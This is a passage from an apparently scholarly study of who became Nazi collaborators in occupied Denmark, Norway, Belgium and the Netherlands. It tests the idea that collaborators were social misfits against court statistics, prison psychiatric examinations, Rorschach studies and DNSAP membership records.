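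The part-time corps doesn't account for the whole excess. Of the 3,353 convicted men born in South Jutland, 57.9 percent had collaborated only within the region. Excluding them removes every local member of the corps who didn't collaborate elsewhere, along with many other men. South Jutlanders still make up about 13 percent of the remaining convicts, a ratio of 2.6.

South Jutland also offers a rough test of the marginality thesis. If fear of the neighbours' disapproval keeps well-placed people out, more settled people should join where the neighbours approve. Among men convicted only of war service, about half of those born in South Jutland were 30 or older at their first offence, compared with 31 percent of the others. This fits the thesis, but the kind of service could explain it just as well, since older men may have been willing to drill on Sundays but not to go to Russia. Data on occupations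 and earlier convictions might help separate the two explanations, but the office did not break them down by birthplace.

The timing of recruitment in the rest of the country fits the thesis less well. Outside South Jutland, the number of men committing their first offence averaged 62 a month in the first half of 1941. The monthly average rose to 144 after Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June, fell to 81 in 1942, and reached 300 between January and mid-September 1944. Part of the increase came from corps that did police-like work inside Denmark, which a man could join without going to the front. Recruitment was thus higher in 1944, when one would expect it to have fallen. Germany was losing the war by then and the Danish parliament had stopped functioning, so joining the German side presumably did more damage to a man's social standing. One would also expect a larger share of recruits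 to be people with little to lose, but the tables don't show whether this happened because they don't combine date with occupation or criminal record.

### Occupations

The occupational figures are much weaker. The table shows some of the categories as percentages of each group of men. "Self-employed" combines owners of farms, workshops, factories and trading businesses.

| | All convicted men | War profiteering only | War service only | Informing only | Ordinary convicts, 1946 |
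|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 14.9 | 42.2 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Liberal professions | 2.3 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Farm employees | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Labourers, no trade given | 17.2 | 4.6 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 20.7 |
| Unknown | 21.6 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 24.1 |

The profiteers look the most prosperous, as expected, because the law they were convicted under was written for people in business. But the men convicted only of war service were also self-employed more often than ordinary convicts. Some of that may again be due to South Jutland, where farmers from the German minority were well placed to join a part-time corps. Farm owners made up 5.4 percent of the war service group and 1.5 percent of ordinary convicts.

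Some of the men's occupations are unknown, so either the collaborators or the ordinary convicts could have had the larger share of general labourers. Labourers made up 17 percent of the collaborators if none of the men with unknown occupations were labourers, and 39 percent if all of them were. For ordinary convicts, the range is 21 to 45 percent. Det Statistiske Departement advised great caution because of the missing occupations and because the groups differed in age.

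The cards may also list an occupation that a man took up after he began to collaborate, because the authorities filled them in when they registered his sentence. A shop assistant who left his job to become a guard could appear as a labourer.

At least 15 percent of the convicted men were recorded as running their own farm or business, and the true share may be higher because some men's occupations are unknown. The movement was therefore not made up entirely of failures, though few people ever claimed it was. To show that self-employed men were underrepresented, we would need the share of self-employed among all Danish men of the same age and district, which the office didn't supply.

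### Earlier convictions

According to the official count, 88.1 percent of the male collaborators had no earlier conviction, compared with 58 percent of men born in Denmark who got more than a fine for an ordinary crime in 1946. This large difference does not by itself show that the collaborators were respectable people.

Comparing collaborators with ordinary convicts can't show whether collaborators were more law-abiding than other men. Ordinary convicts have all broken the law, and people who break it repeatedly tend to get caught repeatedly, so schoolteachers or dockers would also look law-abiding beside them. Testing the marginality thesis requires the share of all Danish men of the same ages who had a record, counted under the same rules. If that share was also 11.9 percent, the collaborators were average. If it was 6 percent, they were about twice as likely as other men to have a record,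 which would give the thesis some support.

The office also ignored fines, cases in which prosecutors had waived the charge, and sentences under laws other than the penal code. It ignored a prison sentence too if the man had finished serving it more than ten years before he first collaborated and had kept out of trouble since. So a man of 45 who had been to prison for theft at 30 could count as having a clean record, as could a man who had paid a dozen fines for drunken brawls.

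Waived charges matter most for the young. According to *Forråelsen*, Bak's historical study of crime in occupied Denmark, the authorities waived charges against 36 percent of male offenders in 1943 and had been readier to do so before the war. A boy caught stealing bicycles might therefore have nothing on his card that counted as an earlier conviction. The youngest collaborators had also had little time to acquire a record. If nobody under 25 had one, then all 1,527 men with earlier convictions were 25 or over, and they made up 20 percent of that age group. The true figure for the older men is therefore between 12 and 20 percent, assuming that they had records at least as often as the younger ones.

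1946 was also an odd year to choose for the comparison. Denmark had no regular police from September 1944 until the liberation, because the Germans dissolved the force and deported about 2,000 officers. After the liberation, treason cases took up so much of the authorities' time that Christiansen, whose work on ordinary crime Bak re-examines, trusted the crime figures again only from 1948. He also found that the wartime increase in crime was not confined to the usual offenders, young unskilled men. If many of those convicted in 1946 were first-time offenders, the 58 percent without a record was higher than in a normal year, and collaborators would have compared even more favourably with the convicts of 1938.

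The earlier crimes were mostly petty. Of the men with a record, 53 percent had been convicted of theft and 31 percent of other property crimes, such as fraud and embezzlement. About 8 percent had been convicted of violence, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all the convicted collaborators. Some of the collaborators may still have acted as thugs during the war.

### Christiansen's surveys

Christiansen's *Mandlige landssvigere i Danmark under besaettelsen* (1950) surveyed 5,107 men convicted under the treason laws of 1945 and 1946. He published a second, more sociological book in 1955. Those laws do not include the separate act against war profiteers, so his survey is more relevant to collaborationists than the official total is. His sample was about 43 percent the size of that total after excluding the men convicted only under the profiteer law.

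Christiansen found earlier convictions among 14.2 percent of the men punished for German military service. The official tables give 10.4 percent for men convicted of war service alone, and 10.8 percent when those with other collaboration offences are included. The gap may arise because Christiansen did not apply the official rule about old sentences and fines. It may also reflect where he found his men. His material overlapped with that of a prison service investigation, which had criminological, psychiatric and psychological parts (Mortensson, *Psykiatrisk Undersøgelse af mandlige Landssvigere i Danmark*). If he drew mainly on prisoners, men with earlier convictions may be overrepresented, because such men got somewhat longer sentences in Klüwer's sample.

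The three figures cover much the same offence, and Klüwer's 19 percent is the highest. The differences are large enough to change the conclusion. If 10 percent of comparable Danish men had a record, the volunteers would be average by the official figure but nearly twice as likely as other men to have a record by Klüwer's. The reliability of a comparison with the general male population therefore depends on how closely the definitions of a record match. If every fine counted for the volunteers but only prison sentences counted for other men, the volunteers would appear more criminal even if they were not.

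### Informers, policemen and profiteers

Differences between kinds of collaborator are easier to establish because the office used the same cards and rules for all of them. The last column of this table again assumes that nobody under 25 had a record, which is the most extreme possible adjustment for age.

| Men convicted only of | Number | Under 21 | 40 or over | Earlier conviction | Highest possible share among men of 25 or over |
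|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police service after September 1944 | 301 | 33.2% | 11.3% | 5.6% | 13% |
| Propaganda and similar help | 759 | 10.8% | 30.2% | 10.3% | 14% |
| War service | 6,930 | 27.8% | 16.9% | 10.4% | 20% |
| War profiteering | 1,114 | 0.5% | 39.6% | 12.8% | 14% |
| Informing | 306 | 18.6% | 28.1% | 27.5% | 41% |

The men in the first row had served in the Hipo corps, the auxiliary police that the Germans set up after dissolving the Danish force, or in a similar body. Such service carried a minimum sentence of ten years. Of these men, 94.4 percent had no earlier conviction, compared with 72.5 percent of the informers. If collaboration had mainly attracted criminals, one would expect to find more of them in this group.

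Neither age nor chance is enough to explain why more of the informers than the policemen had earlier convictions, though Det Statistiske Departement points out that the policemen were younger and that small groups are subject to chance. Even if every policeman with an earlier conviction was 25 or over, only 13 percent of the policemen in that age group would have had one. Among informers of the same age, the share was at least 27.5 percent, unless the younger informers had records more often than the older ones. With about 300 people in each group, the overall difference of 22 percentage points is several times what chance would normally produce.

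The reason for the difference is less clear. Men with a criminal past may have been more inclined to inform. But informing cases usually rested on one person's word against another's, and judges may have been quicker to disbelieve a defendant who had been to prison. Police service left witnesses and often papers, so a clean record helped the accused less. The courts also sentenced 15.4 percent of the informers for ordinary crimes at the same time, compared with 4.7 percent of the men convicted only of war service. This supports the idea that informers really were different, but they may have committed these crimes after they began informing, so the figures can't show that they were marginal beforehand.

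Informers are weak evidence about collaborationists, because a man could report his neighbour to the Germans over a debt or a love affair without caring who won the war. They were also too few to change the total much. Excluding the men convicted only of informing lowers the share with an earlier conviction from 11.9 to 11.5 percent.

Men convicted only of propaganda and similar help are closer to the people the thesis is about, because the section of the law on these offences covered party leaders and pro-German editors, among others. Almost a third were 40 or over, and they had fewer earlier convictions than the profiteers. But occupation is missing for 29.4 percent of them, the highest share among the groups of men, so their social position remains uncertain.

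The profiteers fit the image of the misfit least well. They were mostly over 30, and almost half of those with a known occupation were self-employed. Their criminal records were more often for fraud, embezzlement and similar offences (49 percent) than for theft (36 percent). Combining them with the volunteers would make Danish collaborators look older and better off than the men who served in uniform.

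Convicted women differed from convicted men mainly in their offences. Informing was the main offence of 61 percent of the women and only 6 percent of the men. Most of the female informers started late in the war. The number starting each month rose from fewer than one in 1942 to about 20 in the last winter. Of the women convicted only of informing, 34.3 percent were domestic servants, and the share among ordinary female convicts was almost as high, at 29.7 percent. Of the women convicted only of informing, 9.8 percent had an earlier conviction, about a third of the figure for male informers.

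### Norway: many women, few facts about class

Statistisk Sentralbyrå's *Statistikk over landssvik 1940-1945* (1954) covers 30,002 men and 16,083 women punished in Norway. Women made up 35 percent, against 5 percent in Denmark. The rates below are per 1,000 inhabitants over about 14 and also include 5,299 people whose charges prosecutors waived.

| | All cases | Without people who had only been members |
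|---|---|---|
| Men, towns | 39.9 | 24.8 |
| Men, countryside | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| Women, towns | 18.7 | 5.9 |
| Women, countryside | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Most of the women had only belonged to the NS or one of its organisations, which was a crime in Norway but not in Denmark. Leaving out these passive members lowers the women's share of all cases from a third to less than a fifth. That is still several times the Danish figure, so the law on membership explains much of the difference but not all.

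The Norwegian statistics do not cover class, because the form that prosecutors filled in had no questions about occupation, schooling, income or family background. Statistisk Sentralbyrå explains that these questions were left out because prosecutors and courts were already overworked and the answers would probably have been unreliable. The form did ask whether a marriage had ended in connection with the punishment, but nobody answered.

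In the autumn of 1945 the Norwegian government appointed a committee to study the social circumstances of collaborators. Haakon Bingen surveyed those in prison that December for the committee, but his study never got beyond a manuscript. The committee dropped its plans for other studies because the results would have been too unreliable. Bingen found that people's surroundings strongly influenced whether they joined the NS, and the law professor Johannes Andenæs got the same impression, partly from the court cases. People who joined for this reason can hardly be called isolated, at least not from those who influenced them.

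The map gives this some support. Oslo had the highest rate for men, at 45.7 per 1,000. Oppland and Hedmark, two largely rural counties in the east, followed with 43.1 and 38.9, while Hordaland on the west coast had 9.7. Statistisk Sentralbyrå connects the high rates in Oppland and Hedmark with the party's relatively strong support there before the war, though it warns against firm conclusions about causes. In the 1933 election, four eastern counties (Akershus, Hedmark, Oppland and Telemark) had supplied 73 percent of the party's rural votes, and these four had the highest wartime rates for men after Oslo. Joining the NS must have been easier where some neighbours had voted for it, and the same may have been true in South Jutland. But county figures don't show whether the people who joined in 1941 were the voters of 1933, their sons, or newcomers.

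Norwegian statistics are also a poor guide to differences between kinds of collaborator. The section of the law under which someone was convicted shows roughly what they did in Denmark, but in Norway it depended largely on the sentence. An informer who got more than three years normally appears under the penal code. One who got less appears under the special treason act, in the same category as volunteers for the front with similarly short sentences. A table of offences therefore groups people by how severely the courts punished them, and researchers cannot compare informers with soldiers, as they can in Denmark, without going back to the judgments.

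The party's card index suggests that slightly more than 60,000 people were members at some time during the occupation, many more than at its wartime peak. Those who left before the Quisling Decree of January 1942 almost always escaped punishment, so the conviction figures largely omit them. These early leavers may well have had more to lose than those who stayed, such as a position or customers who had begun to go elsewhere. If so, the convicts will look somewhat more marginal than the people who originally joined.

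### Belgium: two regions, two baselines

Military courts tried collaborators in Belgium. Luc Huyse and Steven Dhondt's *Onverwerkt verleden* (1991), the standard study of the Belgian purge, counts about 405,000 files and about 53,000 convictions, or one conviction for every seven or eight files. Norwegian authorities punished about half of the people they investigated. Belgium convicted a much smaller share, so even a modest bias in whom prosecutors chose to try could have considerably changed the social profile of those convicted.

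Belgian convicts also need to be compared with men from their own region. Courts convicted a larger share of the population in Flanders than in Wallonia, where heavy industry employed many more people. A comparison with all Belgian men therefore understates how working-class the convicts were relative to the men around them. In an invented example, the two regions have equal populations, workers make up 40 percent of the men in Flanders and 60 percent in Wallonia, and two thirds of the convicts are Flemish. If the share of workers among each region's convicts is the same as among its men, 47 percent of all convicts are workers, compared with 50 percent of all men.

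Mixing the regions causes only a small error, much smaller than the one age can cause, but it does more harm to explanations of why people joined. Occupation explains little about why a Flemish clerk joined if the state had punished his father for working with the Germans in the First World War, yet a table of occupations puts him in the same category as a Walloon clerk who followed Degrelle into Rex.

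## Psychological and psychiatric examinations of prisoners

The courts' tables don't show whether collaborators were mentally abnormal. Mortensson, who examined collaborators as a psychiatrist for the Danish prison service in 1947, describes a widespread belief among Danes in 1945 that most were psychopaths or people of low intelligence. Prison staff soon disagreed. They found these men more willing to work, more interested in lessons and easier to deal with than ordinary criminals.

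In the prison service's investigation, Christiansen did the criminological part, Mortensson the psychiatric part, and the school psychologist Thomas Sigsgaard the psychological part, which he published in 1954. This account of Sigsgaard's work comes from Mortensson, who wrote before it was published. Sigsgaard tested the prisoners' intelligence and collected autobiographies from them, and his results on intelligence agreed with Mortensson's impressions. According to Mortensson, all three parts suggested that collaboration was mainly a social problem and secondarily a matter of character and mental disorder. Mortensson mentions no comparison group for Sigsgaard's tests.

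### What the psychiatrist found

Mortensson examined 255 men drawn by lot from Christiansen's survey and 42 others chosen because they had behaved conspicuously in prison. The men were held in two penal camps and a state prison. Most of the Zeitfreiwillige, the German minority's part-time corps, were in a different camp, and the war profiteers had served short sentences in local jails, so the sample lacks both. It also includes only one propagandist. The results therefore apply mainly to soldiers, guards, auxiliary policemen and informers.

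He read extracts from each man's file, collected information from hospitals, prison staff and relatives, and then interviewed and physically examined the man himself. Five prisoners refused to talk. This is how he classified the rest of their personalities and theirs:

| | Drawn by lot | Referred for their behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 21 (8.2%) | 23 |
| Milder peculiarities of character | 110 (43.1%) | 13 |
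| Marked immaturity | 11 (4.3%) | 4 |
| Low intelligence | 7 (2.7%) | 0 |
| Sexual abnormality | 1 (0.4%) | 0 |
| No deviation | 105 (41.2%) | 2 |

"Psychopathy" had a wider meaning then than it has now. It covered any serious and lasting defect of character, and Mortensson divided it into ten types, including insecure, moody and weak-willed people. He classed none of the 44 psychopaths as emotionally cold, which is what the word suggests today, and only one as a fanatic.

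The two columns illustrate selection bias. Among the referred prisoners, 55 percent were diagnosed as psychopaths, nearly seven times the rate among the men drawn by lot. Doctors who treated collaborators in prison mostly met the ones who caused concern, so their impressions are poor evidence about the rest.

Mortensson concluded that collaborators were probably no more abnormal than the average population, but he had no control group to test this. For psychopathy, he compared them with other researchers' figures for the general population, which ranged from 2 to 10 percent. He classed 21 of the prisoners, or 8.2 percent, as psychopaths, a number so small that the true rate among such prisoners could be anywhere from about 5 to 12 percent. If 2 percent of ordinary Danish men were psychopaths by his standard, collaborators were about four times as likely to be psychopaths. If 10 percent were,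 collaborators were slightly less likely to be.

The comparison with ordinary prisoners is firmer. Georg Stürup, who headed the investigation, and Christiansen had found psychopathy in 25 percent of 335 state prison inmates. But this comparison has the same weakness as the official one of earlier convictions, because almost any group of men would look healthy beside long-term prisoners.

The milder peculiarities are even harder to interpret. Altogether, 59 percent of the men deviated from the normal in some way, so Mortensson's conclusion holds only if he would have found similar deviations in more than half of the men outside prison. He was more careful about head injuries. A quarter of the men had suffered one before they began to collaborate. He thought this was a lot, but drew no conclusion because he had no usable figures for other men.

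### Explaining each man afterwards

Mortensson assumed that a psychopath's defects had helped to make him a collaborator, and he thought this was usually true of milder cases too. His case histories show how easy it is to find such explanations once a man is known to have collaborated. One man set out for Jutland to look for work but took a train that went no further than Ringsted. He met members of the Schalburg Corps, a pro-German Danish unit, in a restaurant there and joined. Mortensson uses the story to illustrate the thoughtlessness of people with weak wills. Another man joined the same corps because his wife had moved into its barracks and he wanted to get her back.

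Family histories are particularly easy to fit to a prisoner's collaboration after the fact. A young informer came from a Nazi home, and Mortensson points to his strong attachment to his father, who had initiated him into Nazism as Hitler spoke on the radio. Another prisoner came from a communist home, and the explanation given is defiance of his father. Both explanations may well be true, but if loyalty and rebellion can each lead to collaboration, knowing how a man got on with his father would not have helped anyone predict what he would do in 1940.

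One of Mortensson's findings does support the marginality thesis. Insecurity was the most common type of psychopathy, accounting for 16 of the 44 cases, and he thought it less prominent among ordinary criminals. He inferred that people who felt inferior or isolated within their own group were especially likely to collaborate. In some cases the isolation clearly came before the collaboration. One man had grown up with a brutal, alcoholic stepfather, was shy with women and drifted from place to place before he joined a guard corps. However, more than half of the 44 psychopaths came from the referred group, and almost all the prisoners felt like outcasts by 1947, whatever they had felt before the war.

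Informers were the most disturbed group. Of the 31 whom Mortensson examined, 9 were psychopaths. But 9 of the 31 had been referred to him because of their behaviour in prison, while the other 22 were drawn by lot. If the referred informers were psychopaths as often as other referred prisoners, they account for about five of the nine cases, leaving about four among the 22. That is 18 percent, still twice the average, but four men are too few to rely on. The court statistics support the finding better, since they show that informers had far more earlier convictions than other collaborators.

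### What prison did to the results

Mortensson met his subjects two years after their side had lost the war. Three of the men drawn by lot had suffered a psychotic depression, which in two cases had begun in prison. Prisoners were also very unsure how long they would be held. According to Lyngholm and Lundtofte's *From Revenge to Probation Service*, Hans Tetens, the director of Danish prisons, wrote in 1947 that many prisoners suffered from a "revision neurosis" because the authorities kept reducing sentences. The men's earlier medical histories are a safer guide than their condition in prison, and these were unremarkable. Six of the 255 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital or ward.

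The prisoners also had reasons to control the impression they made on the doctor. Some believed he would help decide on pardons, others that he was looking for unsolved crimes. The most committed Nazis were the least willing to cooperate, and the mentally disturbed were on average the most willing. Soldiers told him they had fought for a cause, guards said they had needed the money, and informers cited personal misfortune. Mortensson considered real idealism rare and most talk of it a rationalisation, but he doesn't explain how he told the two apart.

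Other factors instead made collaborators look healthier than they were. Mortensson found nobody with a serious intellectual disability, and he attributes this to the psychiatric examinations before trial, which had evidently kept such people out of prison. Their absence therefore doesn't show that few of them collaborated.

The diagnoses were not very stable. Before one informer's trial, examiners called him a psychopath unfit for ordinary punishment and recommended secure detention. In prison he behaved nothing like their description, and after his release he got by, though he did not hold a steady job. Mortensson still considered him a psychopath but blamed his upbringing.

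### Inkblots

In *The Quest for the Nazi Personality*, Zillmer, Harrower and colleagues (1995) studied nearly 200 Rorschach records from rank-and-file Nazis. In the Rorschach test, a person looks at ten inkblots and tells the examiner what each might be. One chapter returns to records from Denmark, with a new sample of Danish collaborators and German occupation personnel.

People usually give more than 20 answers in all. The examiner codes each answer for things such as whether the person used the whole blot or only a detail, whether they saw movement or human figures, and whether other people commonly see the same thing. More than half of all people see a bat in the fifth blot, so a bat counts as an ordinary answer. The examiner then looks for patterns across the answers and compares them with those of healthy people and various groups of patients.

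Eric Zillmer, the book's lead author, gives an example of an abnormal answer in *Bats and Dancing Bears*, an interview with Sina Najafi. A doctoral student saw a bear and a map of France dancing together in an inkblot. Either shape is reasonable to see in that blot, but the answer was abnormal because it had a map dancing. The student was later diagnosed with schizophrenia.

In that case a diagnosis confirmed the interpretation, but many other interpretations have no such check. Zillmer suggests that someone who keeps picking out details is probably more comfortable with the trees than with the forest. This is only an analogy until someone shows that such people also focus on details outside the test. Two examiners can agree on how to code an answer and both be wrong about what it means. For a long time examiners did not even agree on the coding, because Hermann Rorschach died a year after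 publishing the test and different schools then scored it in their own ways. John Exner later produced a standard system, which Zillmer says about 90 percent of psychologists use.

Knowing who took a Rorschach test can also influence how it is interpreted. The most famous records come from the Nazi leaders tried at Nuremberg. Rudolf Hess saw part of an insect with blood spots and a devilish mask in one blot, which Miale and Selzer later interpreted as a sign of violent emotion cut off from reality. Molly Harrower then gave ten experts the Nuremberg records mixed with those of other people. According to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*, her results suggest that earlier interpreters had found abnormality because they expected it. Zillmer, Archer and Castino rescored the records with Exner's system in *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals* and found no single disorder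 that fitted the group.

Zillmer only summarizes the results for the rank and file, including the Danish collaborators, in the interview. He puts the number tested in Copenhagen at 209. He reports that the rank and file showed no particular inclination to violence or sadism and had a simple style of solving problems. He describes them as uncreative, easily influenced by authority, reliant on denial and without an "internal moral compass".

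The absence of a common disorder counts against the idea that collaborators were mentally ill. The description of their character is much less reliable. A wary prisoner who gives short, safe answers will seem to have a simple style, and so might a man with little schooling. According to Jewish Currents, the psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale raises a similar doubt about the Nuremberg records, asking what would count as a strange answer from a jailed minister facing execution. Being easily influenced by authority hardly shows that someone was a social misfit. The book cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most of the volunteers, recruited through a newspaper, gave what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to.

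The sample also mixes Danes with Germans, who were serving their own government. An average over both could hide whatever set the Danes apart from their countrymen.

### Norway and the Netherlands

Norwegian psychiatrists started a research project on collaborators straight after the war. Giæver (2004), in *The Psychiatry of Quislingism*, calls its method "puzzlingly shallow". He considers whether the science of the time had nothing better to offer, but gives considerable weight to the possibility that the general ostracism of collaborators had shaped the psychiatrists' own attitude. *Norwegian psychiatry and the trial of Vidkun Quisling* (2012) similarly concludes that the psychiatrists supported the popular belief that collaborators were mentally ill or intellectually handicapped, and that their reports showed this. These later histories of the research give good reason not to count its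 diagnoses as independent support for the marginality thesis.

Danish and Norwegian psychiatrists thus reached nearly opposite conclusions about people who had done similar things. The countries' laws differed, so their prisoners did too, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole contrast. The Norwegian conclusion also agreed with public opinion, while the Danish one suited the prison service Mortensson worked for, which was trying to get collaborators back into jobs. Employers were presumably more willing to hire men described as normal than men described as psychopaths. Mortensson may still be right, but his result would be more convincing if he had also examined some ordinary Danes without knowing who was a collaborator and who wasn't.

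Two Dutch studies dealt with narrower groups. In 1948, A.F.G. van Hoesel wrote about young political offenders. J. Hofman's *De collaborateur* (1981), a Utrecht dissertation reviewed by Belinfante (1983), is a social-psychological study of criminal behaviour in German service. Neither group is a cross-section of the NSB, because most NSB members were neither adolescents nor violent criminals. Hofman also proposed that most Dutch people felt guilty because they had been powerless to resist. If he was right, they had a motive for seeing collaborators as a different kind of person.

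### What the prison authorities thought had gone wrong

Lyngholm and Lundtofte studied the prison and probation files of about 100 Danish convicts, from volunteers with short sentences to members of the Hipo corps, the German-run auxiliary police. The prisons gave young convicts some schooling but made no intensive effort to turn them into democrats. Officials treated a lack of working skills as the main problem, even with convinced Nazis who had fought on the eastern front.

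This is close to Mortensson's view that collaboration was a social problem. But officials had reason to want the men employed whatever had led them to collaborate, because they feared that thousands of people without work would become a permanent and hostile group of outcasts. Dutch authorities treated collaboration as a social problem more explicitly. Lyngholm and Lundtofte cite Helen Grevers's finding that postwar analysis in the Netherlands blamed mainly economic and social motives and that the Dutch designed their re-education accordingly, whereas Belgian authorities tried to teach prisoners to love the nation. The difference probably had more to do with Belgium's divided politics than with any difference in the prisoners' characters.

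The files also show why a man's character should not be judged by what became of him. Of 67 Hipo men, 50 had good prospects in work, housing and family life by the end of their probation, and only four failed completely. Among people with short sentences, only about a third settled smoothly into steady work, and the rest mostly lived on casual, badly paid jobs with spells of unemployment. If instability after release reflected a defective character, the lesser offenders would seem to have had the worse characters. Lyngholm and Lundtofte attribute the difference to the timing of release. The lesser offenders came out in 1946 and 1947, when people were still angry, while the Hipo men came out later, when there was more work and less hatred. One young war volunteer found a job after six months of looking and lost it after eight days, because his colleagues told the employer to choose between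 him and them.

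## Membership registers and recruitment files

Application forms describe people on the day they asked to join, before neighbours, courts or internment camps had changed their lives. They also cover members who were never charged. If enough of them survive, they are therefore the best kind of record for testing whether collaborationists had a poor social position before they joined. Most of the Danish forms survive. Norway has a file of similar quality, but historians obtained its contents through the police.

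### The Danish forms

Resistance members seized the DNSAP's offices on 4 May 1945 and kept the files as they found them. Danes call these files the Bovrup archive because Frits Clausen, the doctor who led the party from 1933, came from the village of Bovrup. According to CPH Post's *Danish Nazi membership archives available online for the first time*, resistance members copied the list of names and published it as a book, and genealogists have since put part of the archive online.

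Djursaa (1980) explains in *Who were the Danish nazis?* that the printed list contains only about half the party's members. Nobody knows how the rest came to be left out. People long thought the list was complete, and two Copenhagen students based a sociological study of the party on it. Djursaa tested their results against a card index arranged by occupation and concluded that they were unreliable.

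She started again from the original application forms and drew 10 percent of them at random. She did not use the quicker method of taking every tenth form because the party had for some years given blocks of membership numbers to different regions, and sampling at regular intervals might have favoured some regions over others. The Danish national archives (Rigsarkivet) now hold her dataset of 4,288 records. The archive contains about 42,000 cards, some for people who joined more than once. Allowing for these, between 38,000 and 39,000 people joined the party at some point, or 1 percent of the population.

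The gaps are mostly in the earliest years. Cay Lembcke, the cavalry captain who founded the party in 1930, apparently took the membership lists with him when Clausen replaced him. The archive therefore has little for 1930 to 1933 except the forms of people who signed up again under Clausen, and anyone who had lost interest by then is missing. The archive is nearly complete from 1934 onwards.

Djursaa recorded each applicant's occupation, trade union, clubs and earlier political party from the forms, along with whether he had a telephone and whether he held an honorary post in a club or union. These answers could test the marginality thesis by showing whether members had been isolated when they applied. The treasurer of a local gymnastics club, for example, is unlikely to have been an outcast. But Djursaa's report gives no results for these answers. A proper test would also need the share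 of all Danes who belonged to clubs, and she had very little comparative material even for other political parties.

She left out earlier convictions because a pilot study showed that the information was unreliable. Applicants wanted to make a good impression, so they were more likely to mention something favourable, such as belonging to a gymnastics club, than a conviction for theft.

The register also includes many members whom the Danish courts never convicted. About 8,000 women joined the DNSAP. They made up 21 percent of the people who joined, while women were 5 percent of the Danes convicted of collaboration. The courts convicted 644 women of any collaboration offence, so at least nine in ten of the party's women had no conviction. In Norway, which punished membership, the two shares were similar. Women were a third of NS members, according to *On Board towards Death* (Schwaller 2013),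 and 35 percent of the people punished.

### Age, sex and the move to the towns

The table gives the ages of DNSAP members in two years, with the representation ratios that follow from Djursaa's percentages.

| Age | Members, 1935 | Members, 1945 | Population | Ratio, 1935 | Ratio, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 17% | 11% | 14% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 21–25 | 21% | 15% | 11% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 26–30 | 18% | 15% | 11% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
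| 31–40 | 19% | 24% | 21% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 41 and over | 26% | 35% | 43% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

More than half the members in 1935 were 30 or younger, so the only fair comparison is with others of their age. By 1945 the party's age distribution was much closer to the country's, because the members who stayed got older and those who had joined young tended to leave a little sooner. The party had not begun to recruit older people, since the correlation between age at joining and year of joining is almost zero (−0.03).

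Some members were too young for questions about their position in society to make sense. Djursaa mentions that young children, and even babies, appear quite often in the files, presumably because their parents had enrolled them.

The share of women among recruits rose from about 10 percent in the early thirties to about 30 percent at the end. Women made up 29 percent of members in Copenhagen but only 13 percent in the countryside. Djursaa suggests that members increasingly recruited within closed circles as other Danes began to avoid them during the occupation. If this is right, some wives joined because of their husbands, who had become isolated after joining.

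The party's geography changed even more. This is where new members lived:

| Year of joining | Copenhagen and suburbs | Other towns | Countryside | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–33 | 5% | 27% | 60% | 8% |
| 1934–35 | 16% | 32% | 51% | 1% |
| 1936–37 | 20% | 31% | 50% | 0% |
| 1938–39 | 28% | 29% | 42% | 1% |
| 1940–41 | 39% | 32% | 20% | 9% |
| 1942–43 | 33% | 32% | 13% | 23% |
| 1944–45 | 32% | 46% | 10% | 12% |

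The early concentration in the countryside probably owes something to party strategy. Van den Berg (2017) writes in *Anton Musserts verzekeringspolis voor Nederland*, a comparison of four collaborationist parties, that Clausen thought Lembcke's programme, a near copy of Hitler's, was aimed at the middle class. Clausen rewrote it to appeal to discontented people in rural areas. He also came from South Jutland, the party's stronghold throughout. Elsewhere Djursaa found only small regional differences, which she thinks mostly reflect how well the party was organised locally and who ran it. A region could thus have many members because it had a capable organiser, whatever its inhabitants were like.

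Almost a quarter of recruits in 1942 and 1943 were Danes who joined while working in Germany. Of all the members, they most closely resemble the standard picture of collaborators as social misfits. Many workers went because they couldn't find a job at home, and a man in lodgings in Hamburg had left his family and clubs behind. He was also away from the neighbours who would have objected to his joining, and he lived among people who approved. The figure in the table would be the same whether these recruits joined because they lacked ties or because their surroundings had changed.

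### Who came early, and who left

Djursaa sorted members into social classes by job title, using a nine-point scale developed by the sociologist Kaare Svalastoga. She found little remarkable in the party's class composition over its whole life, though she had not yet compared it with figures for the population. But members from higher classes tended to join earlier. Of the people who ever joined from the lower upper class, 85 percent had done so by the end of 1940. The figure was 72 percent for the upper middle class, 68 for the middle middle class, 63 for the lower middle class, 57 for the upper working class and 50 for the middle working class.

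The 85 percent figure may be based on few people. If the lower upper class made up 2 percent of the sample, that was about 86 people, and the true figure could be from 77 to 93 percent. But the percentages fall at every step down the scale, a pattern unlikely to arise by chance.

This may not show in the average at all. Suppose that workers were half the population and half of everyone who joined, and that 53 percent of the workers and 69 percent of the other members had joined by the end of 1940, which is close to what Djursaa found. Workers would then make up 43 percent of those who joined by that date and 60 percent of those who joined later. Their representation ratio would be 0.9 in the earlier group and 1.2 in the later one, but exactly 1 for the party as a whole. A party that looks ordinary overall may therefore have first recruited people of slightly above-average social standing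 and later people slightly below the average.

The party's later recruits came from lower down the social scale, which seems to support the marginality thesis, because the party became a pariah after the invasion. However, the end of 1940 is the wrong dividing line, since the Germans invaded in April. If about half of each class had joined by December, at least 19,000 people had joined by then, yet the party had only about 5,000 members at the end of 1939, after a decade of slow recruitment. Unless a very large number of people had joined and left in the thirties, most of the "early" joiners signed up when German soldiers were already in the country.

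Election results also suggest that the change began before the invasion. In the 1935 parliamentary election, the party did better in Copenhagen's well-to-do conservative districts than in its working-class districts, where it was insignificant. By 1939 this difference had disappeared. Voting was secret, so these voters had nothing to fear from their neighbours. Support for the party was therefore spreading down the social scale before there was any occupation to scare off respectable people. The shift from countryside to town also began before the occupation, which sped it up.

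This shift may explain part of the fall in status. Farm owners rank above labourers on a scale of social class, so a party that began among farmers and then recruited in the towns could move down the scale without attracting more people who were badly off by local standards. To rule that out, Djursaa would have had to compare the classes separately for town and country.

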